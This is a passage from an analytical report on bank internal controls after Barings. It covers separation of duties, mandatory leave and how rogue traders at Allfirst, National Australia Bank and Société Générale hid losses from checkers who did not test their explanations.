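The French text required strict independence between the people who commit the bank and those who validate, record and settle the transactions. A bank could achieve this in three ways: give the two groups different bosses up to a sufficiently high level, organise itself so that the functions were clearly separate, or use procedures designed for the purpose, including computerised ones. Computerised procedures are sensible for a bank that handles thousands of trades a day, since software can stop a trader from approving his own entry.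 They are also harder to examine. An organisation chart shows whether two departments have different bosses, but to judge a computerised procedure an examiner has to know who can change the settings and whose passwords work.

Revue Banque reported that the Commission bancaire enforced the regulation through many inspections of internal control, which led to numerous disciplinary proceedings and penalties. In June 2001 a further regulation extended the regime to investment firms. French supervisors also thought their rule agreed closely with international thinking. A study from April 1998, put online by the Banque de France (2017), found very strong convergence between regulation 97-02 and the principles then emerging from Basel and the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank.

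Britain was slower and less specific. The Barings board had seen no need for wholesale changes to banking law. The Financial Services Authority took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998, and its new handbook came into force in December 2001. The binding rule required firms only to take reasonable care to maintain suitable systems and controls. The guidance below that rule advised firms to separate front- and back-office duties where the nature, scale and complexity of the business made this possible and appropriate.

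A firm of five people needs this flexibility because it cannot run four independent departments. But Barings could have made the same argument about its Singapore office. Its managers had decided that the office did not have enough work for a full-time risk manager, although by then Leeson was reporting most of the group's derivatives revenue. A rule that scales with the size of a business works badly if managers measure size by an office's headcount rather than by how much its staff can lose.

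### Two weeks away from the desk

The manual used by US bank examiners already described how banks should separate trading from settlement. On 20 December 1996, citing recent trading losses caused by illegal activities, the Federal Reserve issued a letter about employee leave, *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996). The guidance is based on the observation that most frauds and embezzlements "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer".

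A bank first identifies its sensitive positions. It considers all employees but concentrates on those who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and on anyone who can influence those people. Trading and wire transfer staff deserve particular attention, including those who also reconcile accounts. The Federal Reserve evidently expected some banks to keep combining these jobs, and the absence gives those banks a second safeguard.

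Each of these employees must then stay away for at least two consecutive weeks, and long enough for all pending transactions to clear. Someone else must do their work every day. The guidance treats this last condition as the most important, because if the work piles up, the employee can return and cover up any problems before a colleague sees them. The bank must also cut off the employee's remote access to its systems and forbid other staff to carry out the absent person's instructions.

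Leeson's methods show why this could work. He relied on margin figures invented from day to day and false entries at most month ends. Suppose Barings had sent him on leave for the second half of January 1995, with no calls to the office. His replacement would have had to explain each request for cash to London. The account would have shown a huge balance on 31 January unless someone made the usual false entry. The ban on passing instructions would have mattered more than the ban on remote access, because Leeson rarely needed to touch the records himself.

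The timing of the leave would have mattered too. If Leeson had taken the first two weeks of a month off instead, he could have been back in time to clear the balance, and only the daily requests for margin would have exposed him. Iguchi's scheme needed less upkeep, so two weeks' absence would have exposed him only if, while he was away, a colleague had received something that depended on the missing bonds, such as a statement from Bankers Trust.

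Leeson's absence did give Barings a small warning. SIMEX complained that nobody at the subsidiary could explain the margin shortfall in account 88888 while he was away, and managers then left him to answer the complaint.

The guidance was not a legal requirement. BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?*, a question-and-answer page for bank staff, cites a Federal Reserve contact as saying that no law or Federal Reserve regulation covers vacations. Still, the Federal Reserve expected the banks it supervised, including foreign ones, to comply "with few exceptions", according to its *Suggested Transmittal Letter* (1996) to their chief executives. A bank that exempts someone should document the reason and tell its internal auditors, who also check whether everyone else is following the policy. The guidance remains in force, and its October 2025 revision only removed references to reputational risk.

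### The assumption that someone would check

These rules were a sound response to a bank where one man did both jobs. They mostly specified who could hold which job and whom that person reported to, and an examiner could verify much of this from an organisation chart and a list of system permissions. It was much harder to see whether the staff in the separate office did their work well. Even in a department that meets every requirement for independence, a clerk can file a confirmation unread, or notice a discrepancy and accept the trader's explanation.

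The regulators assumed that people with no stake in a trade would question it. Often they will, but they may be junior, overworked, or unsure what a genuine arbitrage should look like, and the trader may be bringing in much of the bank's profit. The London treasury staff who doubted Leeson's figures had the independence the new rules required, but they kept sending money.

The American guidance relied on this assumption a little less than the others, because it made a second person do the trader's work for two weeks. Even then, the replacement had to notice that something was wrong and report it to someone other than the trader.

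## Allfirst and National Australia Bank, where separate offices did not check

Allfirst, the Baltimore subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB), assigned different people to trade currencies, measure the risk, and confirm and book the trades. John Rusnak, its main currency trader, still hid losses for about five years, and by February 2002 they came to $691 million. Two years later National Australia Bank (NAB) lost A$360 million on currency options, although it also had a back office and a risk department. At both banks the checkers often relied on information that the traders had supplied or could change. The checkers at Allfirst also shared a boss with the traders, and several traders at NAB colluded.

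Most of what is known about Allfirst comes from a report that Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz delivered to the two banks' boards in March 2002. It is usually called the Ludwig report, after Promontory's Eugene Ludwig, a former US bank regulator. The investigators had only 30 days and interviewed about 55 people, but Rusnak refused to talk to them. They regarded their findings as preliminary.

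### An asset made from two options

Rusnak joined Allfirst in 1993 and told his managers that he practised arbitrage between currency options and the currencies themselves, but he mostly made simple bets with forwards, which are agreements to exchange currencies at a fixed rate on a later date. In about 1997 he bought a lot of yen this way, the yen fell, and he began to record fictitious options to hide the loss.

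A put option on the yen gives its holder the right to sell yen at a fixed price, called the strike. If the strike is far above the market price, the option is "deep in the money" and sells for a large premium, because the holder could exercise it immediately at a profit. Rusnak typically entered two such options at once, both with the same bank in Tokyo or Singapore and with the same strike and premium. He supposedly sold one, which expired that day, and bought the other, which ran for about a month.

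Suppose Rusnak had a $10 million loss to hide and gave each option a premium of $10 million. Allfirst appeared to receive $10 million and pay out the same amount, so no cash moved. For a few hours its books showed a liability for the option sold and an equal asset for the option bought. At the end of the day the sold option expired and the liability disappeared, but the $10 million asset stayed on the books and offset the real loss. When the bought option neared expiry, Rusnak replaced it with new fictitious options.

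Anyone who understood options could have seen that the pairs made no sense. An option that lasts a month should cost more than one that lasts a few hours. The bank in Tokyo had also apparently bought very valuable options repeatedly and let them lapse the same day. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day of the trade, and nobody looked for them.

### The checks around Rusnak

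Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade, which should have ended the scheme immediately because no bank in Asia had any record of the options. Rusnak at first forged confirmations from brokers, but he mostly stopped in September 1998. By then he had apparently persuaded the back-office employee responsible that two options with no net payment between them did not need confirming. Agreeing also spared the employee from calling Tokyo in the middle of the night. The employee later claimed that more senior staff had approved skipping these confirmations at a meeting in early 2000, but the practice had begun well before then. The investigators considered the failure to confirm these trades the most critical lapse.

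The staff who valued Rusnak's positions got their exchange rates from him. Allfirst's rules required independent prices for the monthly valuation, but a regulator complained in 1995 that the bank was not getting them, and internal auditors repeated the complaint in 1998. Managers then corrected the process for monthly rates but left the daily rates open to manipulation. In 2000 a risk-control analyst set out to download the daily rates from Reuters, a financial data service, but Rusnak suggested a feed from one of his own files, and the rates then passed through his computer before reaching everyone else. In July an analyst from the bank's separate risk assessment group wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." Her colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a data feed to the back office.

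The following spring she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet. The cells for the yen and the euro, the two currencies Rusnak traded most, took their rates from his computer instead of Reuters. Their group downgraded one rating from "Good" to "Weak", but the overall rating remained "Acceptable", and the back office did not start downloading its own rates until October. Nobody checked the old rates. Internal auditors were reassured that his current rates matched the market, but AIB's specialists later found that he had falsified them until about April 2001, when the analysts asked for the file. The hidden loss grew by about $373 million that year, and checking the old rates in the spring might have prevented much of that increase.

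The middle office also relied on Rusnak for its main measure of risk, value at risk, which estimates how much a set of positions could lose, short of a very unusual event. Allfirst's model simulated 1,000 sets of market rates and took the tenth-worst result, so the chance of a larger loss should have been about 1 per cent. Rusnak's limit was $1.55 million. His fictitious options lowered the figure because they seemed to hedge his real positions. He lowered it further by reporting "holdover" trades, supposedly made too late in the day for the trading system. The employee who calculated the figure took these trades from a spreadsheet that drew on Rusnak's computer, and never compared them with the next day's entries. AIB's specialists sampled 58 days and found that Rusnak had used holdovers on 52 of them, sometimes leaving the same one in place for three days.

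From 1999, Rusnak did most of his real trading through what became prime brokerage accounts at Bank of America and Citibank. A prime broker settles a client's trades with the rest of the market, so the client deals only with the broker. Hedge funds often use these accounts, but banks rarely do. Rusnak's managers liked the idea partly because it would reduce back-office work. The broker rolled each day's trades into a forward contract, which the two sides settled in cash once a month. Neither side posted collateral between settlements, so Rusnak faced nothing like the daily margin calls at Barings. Allfirst's back office did not record the underlying trades. Rusnak also entered false trades in the system for these accounts and reversed them before each settlement.

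He still had to find cash once a month. In 2001 he sold five real options, deep in the money, for a total of $300 million. The sales were in effect loans from the buyers, which Allfirst would almost certainly have to repay when the options came due a year later. He then removed the debts from the books by entering fictitious repurchases of the options.

In spring 1999 some of the back-office staff complained that they could not get confirmations for the prime brokerage accounts. Rusnak and his supervisors answered that the staff did not understand how the accounts worked. David Cronin, the treasurer, briefly suspended Rusnak's use of the accounts, and the supervisors promised to review every trade in future. The investigators found no evidence that they did. Rusnak berated back-office staff and, according to some documents from the time, threatened to have them fired. The head of the back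 office collected emails about his behaviour and took them to Cronin, who called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other respectfully.

In June 2000 the back office asked about another missing confirmation. Rusnak produced one with that day's date, although he had booked the trade earlier. Managers accepted it without asking whether he had made the trade only after the back office asked about it. The investigators thought episodes like this may have led staff to see confirmation as a pointless formality.

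Internal auditors checked none of Rusnak's confirmations in 1999. In August 2000 they sampled 25 trades, mostly in exchange-traded products, where a false entry is easier to find anyway. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were fictitious, so the auditors had roughly an even chance of picking a false one. Sampling two options would have raised the chance of finding a false one to about 75 per cent, and sampling five would have raised it to more than 95 per cent.

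Rusnak took holidays, but Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer while he was away. This defeated the purpose of the two-week absence that the Federal Reserve had recommended in 1996.

### How the back office found the options

In December 2001 the direct supervisor of the employee who handled confirmations noticed two option tickets on his desk with no confirmations attached. The employee said the trades offset each other. The supervisor replied that they did not, because they expired on different dates, and that every trade needed confirming anyway. He heard nothing more and assumed the employee had confirmed the trades.

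On 30 January 2002 he saw two more unconfirmed tickets. This time he had the employee search the files and call the banks in Asia that night. The search found 12 unconfirmed trades, and the banks either had no such options on their books or did not trade them at all. Two days later Rusnak left 12 written confirmations on the employee's desk. He had made them on his own computer, with counterfeit logos, and stored them in a file labelled "fake docs". On Monday, 4 February, Rusnak did not come to work. He later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of seven and a half years, according to the magazine The Treasurer (2004).

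One night of telephone calls exposed a scheme that had lasted for years. The same calls would have exposed it at the end of 1999, when the hidden loss was $89.8 million.

### One boss for all three offices

The heads of Allfirst's front, middle and back offices all reported to Cronin. The middle and back offices had previously reported to Bob Ray, who ran the front office, but Allfirst moved them in response to a supervisory recommendation. The Ludwig report concluded that Ray still seemed to have more influence over them than Cronin did, because Cronin too often deferred to him in disputes. Ray strongly defended Rusnak and tried to have the risk assessment group send him all its questions about Rusnak's trading.

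At Allfirst, disagreements between traders and checkers were settled by Cronin, who was responsible for trading profits and also controlled what the bank spent on checking. He let key controls weaken while Allfirst was trying to cut costs. When staff challenged the forged confirmations on 1 February, Ray agreed that they looked odd, but warned that if Rusnak quit, the loss of his profits would force job cuts in the back office.

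A shared boss can also keep senior managers from learning about a problem. Cronin twice suspended Rusnak's trading and did not tell his own managers. In May 2001 AIB's chief executive, Michael Buckley, heard from a market source that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily, and called Cronin. Cronin replied in writing that turnover averaged $159 million a day. The next month he began to receive daily reports, which showed turnover of nearly $4 billion on some days. If the back office had reported to someone else, Buckley could have asked that person too.

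The investigators recommended that the back office, and perhaps the middle office, report to the chief executive through a separate chain, such as the chief financial officer's. Neither internal audit nor the risk assessment group had commented on the existing arrangement. However, notes by the head of risk assessment suggest that he at least meant to raise part of it with the chairman in March 2001.

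The reporting line does not explain the whole loss. Cronin's pay did not depend on Rusnak's trading, and by his own account he ordered Rusnak's positions closed in January 2002, before the back office found the false options. The employee who skipped the confirmations apparently did so without his direct supervisor's knowledge, and he could have done the same under a different treasurer. A separate reporting line would probably have mattered more in the disputes over the prime brokerage accounts in 1999 and the data feed in 2000, when the checkers knew something was wrong but could not get it fixed.

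### Four traders at National Australia Bank

Luke Duffy ran NAB's currency options desk. He and three of his traders, Gianni Gray, David Bullen and Vince Ficarra, worked together from the dealing rooms in Melbourne and London to hide losses. Rajwade (2004), in *Internal control of derivatives*, traces the manipulation to the financial year 2000–01, when the desk overstated its book by A$4 million.

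Two reports describe what happened at NAB, one by PwC, an accounting firm the bank hired, and one by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks. Catherine Walter (2004), a NAB director, argued in a letter to the board that PwC was not independent because its staff had worked in the bank's internal audit department. The bank's legal advisers disagreed, pointing out that APRA had attended most of PwC's interviews. Another firm, Deloitte, reviewed the parts that concerned PwC's own work. APRA's report also matched many of PwC's findings, according to *NAB releases Apra report*, so the main facts seem reliable.

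The Treasurer describes how the traders exploited a gap in the bank's daily checks. At about 8 a.m. they entered false trades or false rates, which changed the profit reported for the previous day. They reversed the entries before the operations staff started checking trades at 9 a.m., so the bank calculated its profit from different records than the ones it checked. It could have closed the gap by freezing the records at 8 a.m. and checking those.

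According to The Treasurer, by October 2003 the back office had stopped checking options trades between two desks of the same bank, and the traders noticed. These internal trades have no outside party to confirm them, so the back office can only check them by looking for the matching entry on the other desk. Once it stopped, the traders could enter one side of a trade and leave it there, and they no longer had to correct the records before 9 a.m.

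The losses then grew quickly, as the desk had built up a large exposure to the falling US dollar. By Walter's figures, they rose from under A$10 million at the end of August 2003 to A$75 million in December and A$175 million on 13 January 2004. Walter was criticising the committee that had taken over responsibility for risk in August, but the timing fits what the traders discovered in October. East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004) reported that the bank announced a loss of A$185 million, then added A$175 million after revaluing the whole book.

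Revaluing the book properly had been difficult because the traders could influence the prices. They had access to the models that the middle office used to value options, and they overpriced some of their own options with them. The bank also took rates from outside firms, but at least two of the traders prepared schedules of rates and emailed them to those firms, according to FX Markets' *NAB "collusive broker" speculation grows*. Both official reports referred to evidence of collusion. If a firm returned the traders' figures, its rates gave the bank no independent check on the traders' prices.

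The middle office did send warnings. The desk repeatedly broke its value-at-risk limits, and the head of foreign exchange, the traders' direct supervisor, approved the breaches. The Federal Reserve would have expected that approval to come from outside the trading area. APRA's chairman, John Laker, said the regulator had tried to warn NAB's chairman as early as January 2003, according to VOA News' *National Australia Bank Comes Under Heavy Criticism*. The bank had five risk committees, two of them at board level. The board's risk committee met only once between the end of August and the discovery of the losses.

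Dennis Gentilin, a young trader at the bank, finally blew the whistle on his colleagues, as he recounts in *NAB whistleblower Dennis Gentilin on how to avoid ethical failures* (2017), an interview with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). He had worried for some time about the desk's "smoothing", or misreporting trades to even out its daily profits. A senior manager brushed him off when he first raised it, according to *The whistleblower who saved a bank*, a post by Speeki, a company that sells whistleblowing services. The warning in January 2004 reached the chief executive the same evening, and staff worked through the night to trace the trades, as Ansley reported that month. By morning they had found losses of up to A$180 million.

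The bank dismissed the four traders and four senior managers, according to Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*. All four traders went to prison. At their trial, Bullen and Ficarra said they had believed that the manipulation was common practice and that they were following instructions, The New Zealand Herald reported. The jury did not accept this defence, but it plausibly explains how a group comes to take part in such manipulation. The head of the desk took part, smoothing had gone on for years, and the bank had paid the four traders A$790,000 in bonuses in September 2003.

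### What the two losses added to the lesson of 1995

Allfirst would have passed the obvious check after Barings, which was whether one person held both jobs. A better test would have been to trace each figure a checker used back to where it entered the bank. Rusnak's exchange rates, holdover trades and forged confirmations all came from his own computer. At NAB the rates did come from outside, but the traders had already influenced the source, so the test also has to cover whether the source is independent of them. Falsified quotes later caused trouble at Macquarie too. A bank therefore has to choose its own sources and keep traders from supplying them with answers.

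Reporting lines can be traced in the same way. At Allfirst, the front-office and back-office lines met one level up, at Cronin. Germany had required banks since 1995 to keep these lines separate up to the management board, but Allfirst provided a detailed record of what can happen when they meet lower down.

Collusion is harder to design against, because segregation of duties assumes that a second person will object. At NAB, the people closest to the trades were helping to hide them. Money Management's *NAB rogue traders jailed* adds that Bullen influenced other dealers to process fictitious trades. Adding a fifth trader to approve the desk's entries would have achieved little if Duffy had chosen him. But a scheme that involves several people is visible to more colleagues, and one of them may report it, though NAB was lucky that Gentilin tried again to do so.

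NAB also had a chance to learn from Allfirst. In May 2002, two months after the Ludwig report, a PwC partner then running internal audit for NAB's corporate and institutional bank briefed the board's audit committee on the case. According to Walter, the briefing covered why the circumstances at Allied Irish did not apply to NAB, though she acknowledged that PwC disputed this reading of the minutes.

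## Société Générale, where alerts were raised and explained away

Société Générale's checkers were more independent than Allfirst's. The staff who recorded and controlled trades at its investment bank in Paris belonged to an operations division with its own managers, and finance and risk departments checked the figures again. Between June 2006 and January 2008, these staff repeatedly asked Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, about oddities in his trades. They accepted his answers, and by 18 January 2008 he had secretly bet €49 billion on European share indices. The bank lost a net €4.9 billion.

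The fullest account is *Mission Green* (2008), a report that Société Générale's own inspectors finished that May. The bank had an interest in how its managers were judged, and the inspectors could not question Kerviel's assistant or his former manager. But they traced the false entries through the bank's systems, and the criminal courts later accepted the main facts.

### Kerviel's job

Kerviel joined the bank's middle office in August 2000, became an assistant to traders, and was a junior trader from 2 January 2005, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris in *Arrêt du 19 Décembre 2018* (2018). He held no control job while he was trading. Common accounts that he kept a role in the back office, as Leeson did, or logged in with colleagues' passwords are wrong.

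The bank at first suspected seven cases of unauthorised access to its systems. Its inspectors found that colleagues had misread the evidence, according to their interim report, which is attached to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). In May they reported finding no use of a colleague's login without that colleague's knowledge.

Kerviel had worked in the middle office, where he learned the checks and made friends with people who ran them. The bank also hadn't fully separated the duties of traders and their assistants. Its rules allowed only trading assistants to enter provisions, which are manual corrections to a position's calculated value, but the software let traders enter them too.

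He was authorised to work with turbo warrants, which the bank sold to clients who wanted to bet on a share or an index with little money down. He hedged them by trading the underlying asset. From July 2007 he also bought competitors' mispriced turbos and hedged those with futures. In both businesses, the warrants and their hedges should have roughly offset each other, and his whole desk could carry no more than €125 million of market risk overnight.

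### Three kinds of false entry

Kerviel's bets were real futures trades, and the bank recorded them correctly. He hid them by entering fictitious offsetting trades in the front-office system, which supplied the figures for measuring risk. The inspectors counted 947 of these fictitious trades. Kerviel mostly chose ones that never reached the reconciliation with the clearer.

In nearly 700 cases he left the other party's name blank or entered "pending", a label that staff legitimately use while they wait for a client's details. Such a trade counted towards the desk's risk but did not pass into the back office's systems or the accounts. In about 200 cases he named ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank. Nobody confirmed trades within the group, and staff reconciled the two companies' positions only once a month. He also gave many trades a start date well in the future, because banks normally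 confirm those only a few days before they begin. He cancelled each trade before the check fell due, or at the latest when someone asked about it, and entered a new one. The inspectors acknowledged that a few of the trades with no name may have been honest mistakes.

These entries could offset an open position. Once Kerviel closed a position, its profit or loss became final and he had to hide it separately, using pairs of fictitious trades, each a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he entered a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company Solarworld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The pair left no position but created a false loss of about €22.7 million (2,266,500 × €10) to set against real profits. The inspectors found 115 transactions of this type. Kerviel used the same placeholder names and late start dates as before,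 and cancelled the trades before anyone had to confirm or settle them.

He also used false provisions, and the inspectors found at least nine. These ranged from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion, while an ordinary provision was rarely more than a few hundred thousand euros. Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he could hide a gain for several days and remove the entry before the check.

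These methods let him more or less choose the result he reported. The figures below, from *Mission Green*, are for the portfolio where he recorded most of his bets on the DAX, the main German share index.

| Month in 2007 | Result without the false trades | Effect of the false trades | Result in the bank's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −€15.7 million | +€16.3 million | +€0.6 million |
| February | +€45.0 million | −€44.0 million | +€1.0 million |
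| March | −€27.8 million | +€29.3 million | +€1.4 million |

A manager who looked only at the last column would have seen a small business growing steadily.

### From €10 million to €49 billion

In July 2005 Kerviel took his first large hidden position, about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz. By August 2006 he was hiding about €140 million. In late January 2007 he began selling DAX futures, a bet that the index would fall. *Kerviel case* (2016), Société Générale's public answer to his version of events, puts his paper loss in June at €2.5 billion. By 19 July the position exceeded €30 billion, and he closed it in August. He built another of €30 billion by the end of October, closed that too, and finished the year with a hidden profit of €1.5 billion.

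That profit was more than 30 times his official earnings of €43 million, and nobody could have made it within the desk's limit, so he hid it. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he reversed his bet and bought €49 billion of index futures, more than the bank's own capital of €31.3 billion at the end of 2007. Bank staff discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days, in a very poor market, at a loss of €6.4 billion. Subtracting the €1.5 billion gain leaves the net loss of €4.9 billion.

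The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had taken money for himself, but he used some of the hidden profits to improve his official results. He declared €25 million from trading competitors' turbos, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to that business. His bonus for 2006 was €60,000. For 2007 he asked for €600,000, and a manager discussed about half that amount with him.

### The 74 alerts

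The inspectors defined an alert as any email exchange in which control staff found an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 alerts and linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly. They could not establish a link for the other 10.

| Type of check | Alerts | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | a sudden €0.5 billion rise in one portfolio's stress-test figure | blame recording problems, notify Kerviel and his managers, wait for the figure to return to normal |
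| Front-office results against the accounts | 13 | a €7 billion trade with a placeholder as the other party | accept Kerviel's correction, even an improbable one |
| Front-office trades against back-office records | 10 | six trades marked "pending" | ask Kerviel to fix the entry |
| Review of account balances | 7 | swings of more than €50 billion | check that the desk's own data explained the balance |
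| Details of new trades | 6 | a trade due to mature on a Saturday | accept Kerviel's explanation |
| Results against those of group companies | 5 | a €1.1 billion difference with ClickOptions | accept that someone had entered the wrong party |
| Six other checks | 8 | a fictitious trade missing from the clearer's records | accept a promise to cancel it |

Staff nearly always followed the procedures, and the inspectors found only three lapses. But the procedures told staff to clear a discrepancy without requiring them to test the trader's explanation or report a large anomaly to their own superiors, and few people did either on their own initiative. Kerviel could therefore close almost any alert by cancelling the trade that had caused it. In February 2007, the reconciliation with the clearer caught one of his fictitious trades, but the back office dropped the matter when the middle office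 emailed that the trade would be cancelled.

When a cancellation was not enough, Kerviel forged evidence. The inspectors identified seven emails that he had made up and forwarded to colleagues as if they came from outside firms. The bank's email archive contained no originals. He also varied his methods so he would rarely face the same person twice, and nobody connected the separate complaints.

The bank had no obvious checks on cancelled or altered trades, placeholder names, distant start dates, very large gross amounts or mid-month provisions. A simple list of cancellations by trader would probably have singled Kerviel out. The bank began to monitor deletions after the fraud.

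It is hard to blame the more junior staff much. Trading volumes had doubled in a year, the middle office was short of people, and anyone who telephoned an outside firm about every missing name would soon have fallen behind. In April and again in May 2007, the middle office took its doubts to two of Kerviel's senior managers, who did nothing. Still, the discrepancies ran to billions of euros, and even a clerk who didn't understand turbo warrants could have seen that this was too much to settle with an email from the trader.

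### Why the margin payments did not expose him

Kerviel's futures were real, so the bank had to pay margin on them. At Barings, demands for cash were the clearest warning, but Société Générale was far larger and paid each clearer a single daily total for all its traders, in which his gains and losses did not stand out.

Fimat, a brokerage subsidiary that cleared the bank's trades on the German exchange Eurex, sent the middle office a daily statement of deposits by account. Kerviel's main account made up about a quarter of the equity derivatives division's net deposits there from April 2007, and 60 per cent in early November. But the staff who received the statement only had to cover the total, and they did not know that the account was used only for his trading. The monthly breakdown of the cost went to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study it. In the first 18 days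 of January 2008, the back office had to add more than €500 million in cash to the deposits on five occasions, compared with once in all of 2007, but no procedure required anyone to ask why.

### What his managers missed

Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. For two and a half months, the desk's most senior trader approved most of its results without really checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main business. By the end of March, he had bet about €5.5 billion.

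The new manager had no experience of running a trading desk. He checked every day that the desk's net position was within the €125 million limit, and the fictitious trades kept it there. He did not regularly open the list of the day's trades or the tool that explained profits and losses. The inspectors believed either would have revealed the fraud. His boss knew he was inexperienced but gave him little help.

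Kerviel's official profits were suspicious too. They grew sixfold in 2007 and made up 59 per cent of the desk's earnings, but no manager asked for a detailed explanation.

In November 2007 Eurex sent the bank two letters about Kerviel's trading. Among other things, Eurex asked about the purchase of 6,000 DAX futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion, almost ten times the entire desk's overnight limit. The compliance department forwarded Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react. The explanations contradicted Eurex about whether Kerviel had been buying or selling. Eurex was wrong on that point, which may have made his answers look better than they were. In December the bank offered Eurex a conference call and got no reply. Meanwhile, Fimat had begun investigating the growth of the business Kerviel was sending it. Its investigators suggested contacting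 Société Générale, but Fimat's managers thought this premature.

Kerviel also avoided holidays, during which a colleague would have had to take over his false trades. The head of Delta One, the group that included his desk, formally raised this with him four times but accepted his explanations, which often referred to his father's death, and nobody made him take leave. Kerviel later sued the bank, partly for not letting him take his leave, but the Cour d'appel de Paris found that he had avoided it for his own reasons.

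### The capital calculation

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was using eight fictitious forwards with ClickOptions to hide his €1.5 billion profit. On 2 January he asked operations staff to replace ClickOptions with an outside broker, probably because the year-end comparison between the bank and ClickOptions was approaching. The broker was small and had no collateral agreement with the bank, so the trades would produce no margin calls. But a trade without collateral exposes a bank to a larger loss if the other party fails.

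On 7 January the risk department's daily report showed a huge exposure to the broker, and staff suspected an error. An employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. Kerviel cancelled the eight trades on 9 January, the exposure disappeared from the report, and the risk department closed the case. He then used a false provision of almost €1.5 billion to hide the profit instead.

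This time Kerviel cancelled the trades too late. On 8 January the back office had sent the finance department a copy of them to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold against possible defaults. Kerviel could delete the trades from the live system but not from that copy. When the results came out on 15 January, the eight trades added about €3 billion to the risk-weighted total on which the capital requirement was based.

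It took three more days to expose Kerviel. The finance staff first heard that the trades no longer existed, and the middle office assured them it had received confirmations, which were forged. But they still had to decide how to treat the trades in the year-end figures, and Kerviel's explanations did not help them. At a meeting on 17 January, having learned that the missing collateral agreement was the problem, he claimed the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank, which cut the figure to about €390 million. The next day he produced another forged email. An employee on the trading side who could not follow the story went to see Kerviel and kept pressing him. Managers then decided to call Deutsche Bank, where a trader said he had not dealt with Kerviel for a year.

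As at Allfirst, the scheme ended as soon as someone asked the other party directly. The staff who handled earlier alerts could have done the same, but they had generally stopped asking questions once the figures agreed.

### The assistant

The inspectors also suspected that Kerviel's trading assistant, a middle-office employee, had colluded with him. In February 2008 they had found no evidence of an accomplice, but by May they had found that almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades, and seven of the nine false provisions, had been entered under the assistant's login. The assistant had also sent Kerviel an email on 31 December 2007 whose subject line gave a valuation of €1,464,129,513, close to the hidden profit. The inspectors described these findings as indications of collusion and left the courts to decide whether he had colluded.

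His job included recording trades for Kerviel, and the inspectors could not ask him about any of this because of the criminal investigation. According to Société Générale, the courts held Kerviel alone criminally liable. In a 2016 judgment that the Cour d'appel de Paris later quoted, judges in Versailles described Kerviel as the only person with an interest in the fraud.

Even if the assistant was innocent, his position was a weak point in the bank's controls. He belonged to the operations division and was supposed to provide the first check on Kerviel, but he spent his days helping Kerviel. Other departments also took their questions to him. When one of them asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, he passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged, so the department received the trader's own answer from someone formally independent of the front office.

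### Did his superiors know?

Kerviel claimed that his bosses knew what he was doing and turned on him only when the trades lost money, according to The Independent's *Rogue trader Jerome Kerviel's appeal against his conviction is thrown out*. He was partly right, since a former manager had discussed unauthorised bets with him by email from November 2004 and tolerated them if he closed them the same day. In July 2005 the manager reprimanded him for holding one overnight. In 2015 a source close to the original investigation said that his managers must have known about his risky dealings, according to Euronews' *Lawyers call for case review in France's biggest rogue trader scandal*.

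The bank replied that Kerviel had told investigators, "I hid my positions by entering fictitious trades." It added that no bank would knowingly risk one and a half times its capital on one trader's bet. This reply is convincing for the enormous positions of 2007 and 2008, but less so for the smaller ones, which Kerviel could have been hiding from the control departments while his own managers ignored them. The inspectors found that his superiors knew neither the size of the positions nor how he concealed them. The bank accepted that its controls had been inadequate, and the French Banking Commission fined it for them.

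A Paris criminal court convicted Kerviel in October 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data. An appeal court upheld the verdict in 2012, with a five-year prison sentence and an order to repay the whole €4.9 billion. In March 2014 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld the conviction but overturned the repayment order. Until then, a victim's carelessness had not reduced the damages French criminal courts awarded for a deliberate offence against property. La Semaine Juridique's *Faute contre fraude* (2016) ranked the 2014 decision among the most remarkable reversals in French criminal case law in decades.

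The case went to the appeal court in Versailles, which in September 2016 held Kerviel only partly responsible and cut the damages to €1 million, about 0.02 per cent of the loss. The judges found that the bank's "multiple faults" had played a major and decisive part, according to Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank*. They attributed these faults to managers who had chosen profit over caution, rather than to a few isolated lapses, a much harsher view than the inspectors'. Société Générale called the smaller sum realistic, given what Kerviel could pay.

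Kerviel also challenged his dismissal. French employers must act within two months of learning about misconduct, and in June 2016 a labour tribunal decided that the bank had waited longer than that. It awarded him about €455,000. The Cour d'appel de Paris overturned the award in December 2018, three months after a judicial commission rejected his request for a retrial.

In March 2021, the Cour de cassation (2021) rejected Kerviel's final appeal over his dismissal. It held that his conviction for breach of trust depended on the bank not having known about his activities, so the labour judges had to accept that as settled. The ruling therefore adds no new evidence about what his managers knew. The court also approved the lower court's view that serious failures of internal control had made the fraud possible but did not make Kerviel's misconduct less grave.

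## Stricter rules after Société Générale, 2008 to 2026

Société Générale already had the separate offices that France had required since 1997, and its staff had mostly followed their procedures. After the loss, regulators therefore began to specify the procedures themselves, including which trades to confirm, which figures to watch and whom to tell when a trader's answer made no sense. Most of what they published is guidance, and the penalties come from broader laws on how banks must run their business.

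### What the French minister proposed

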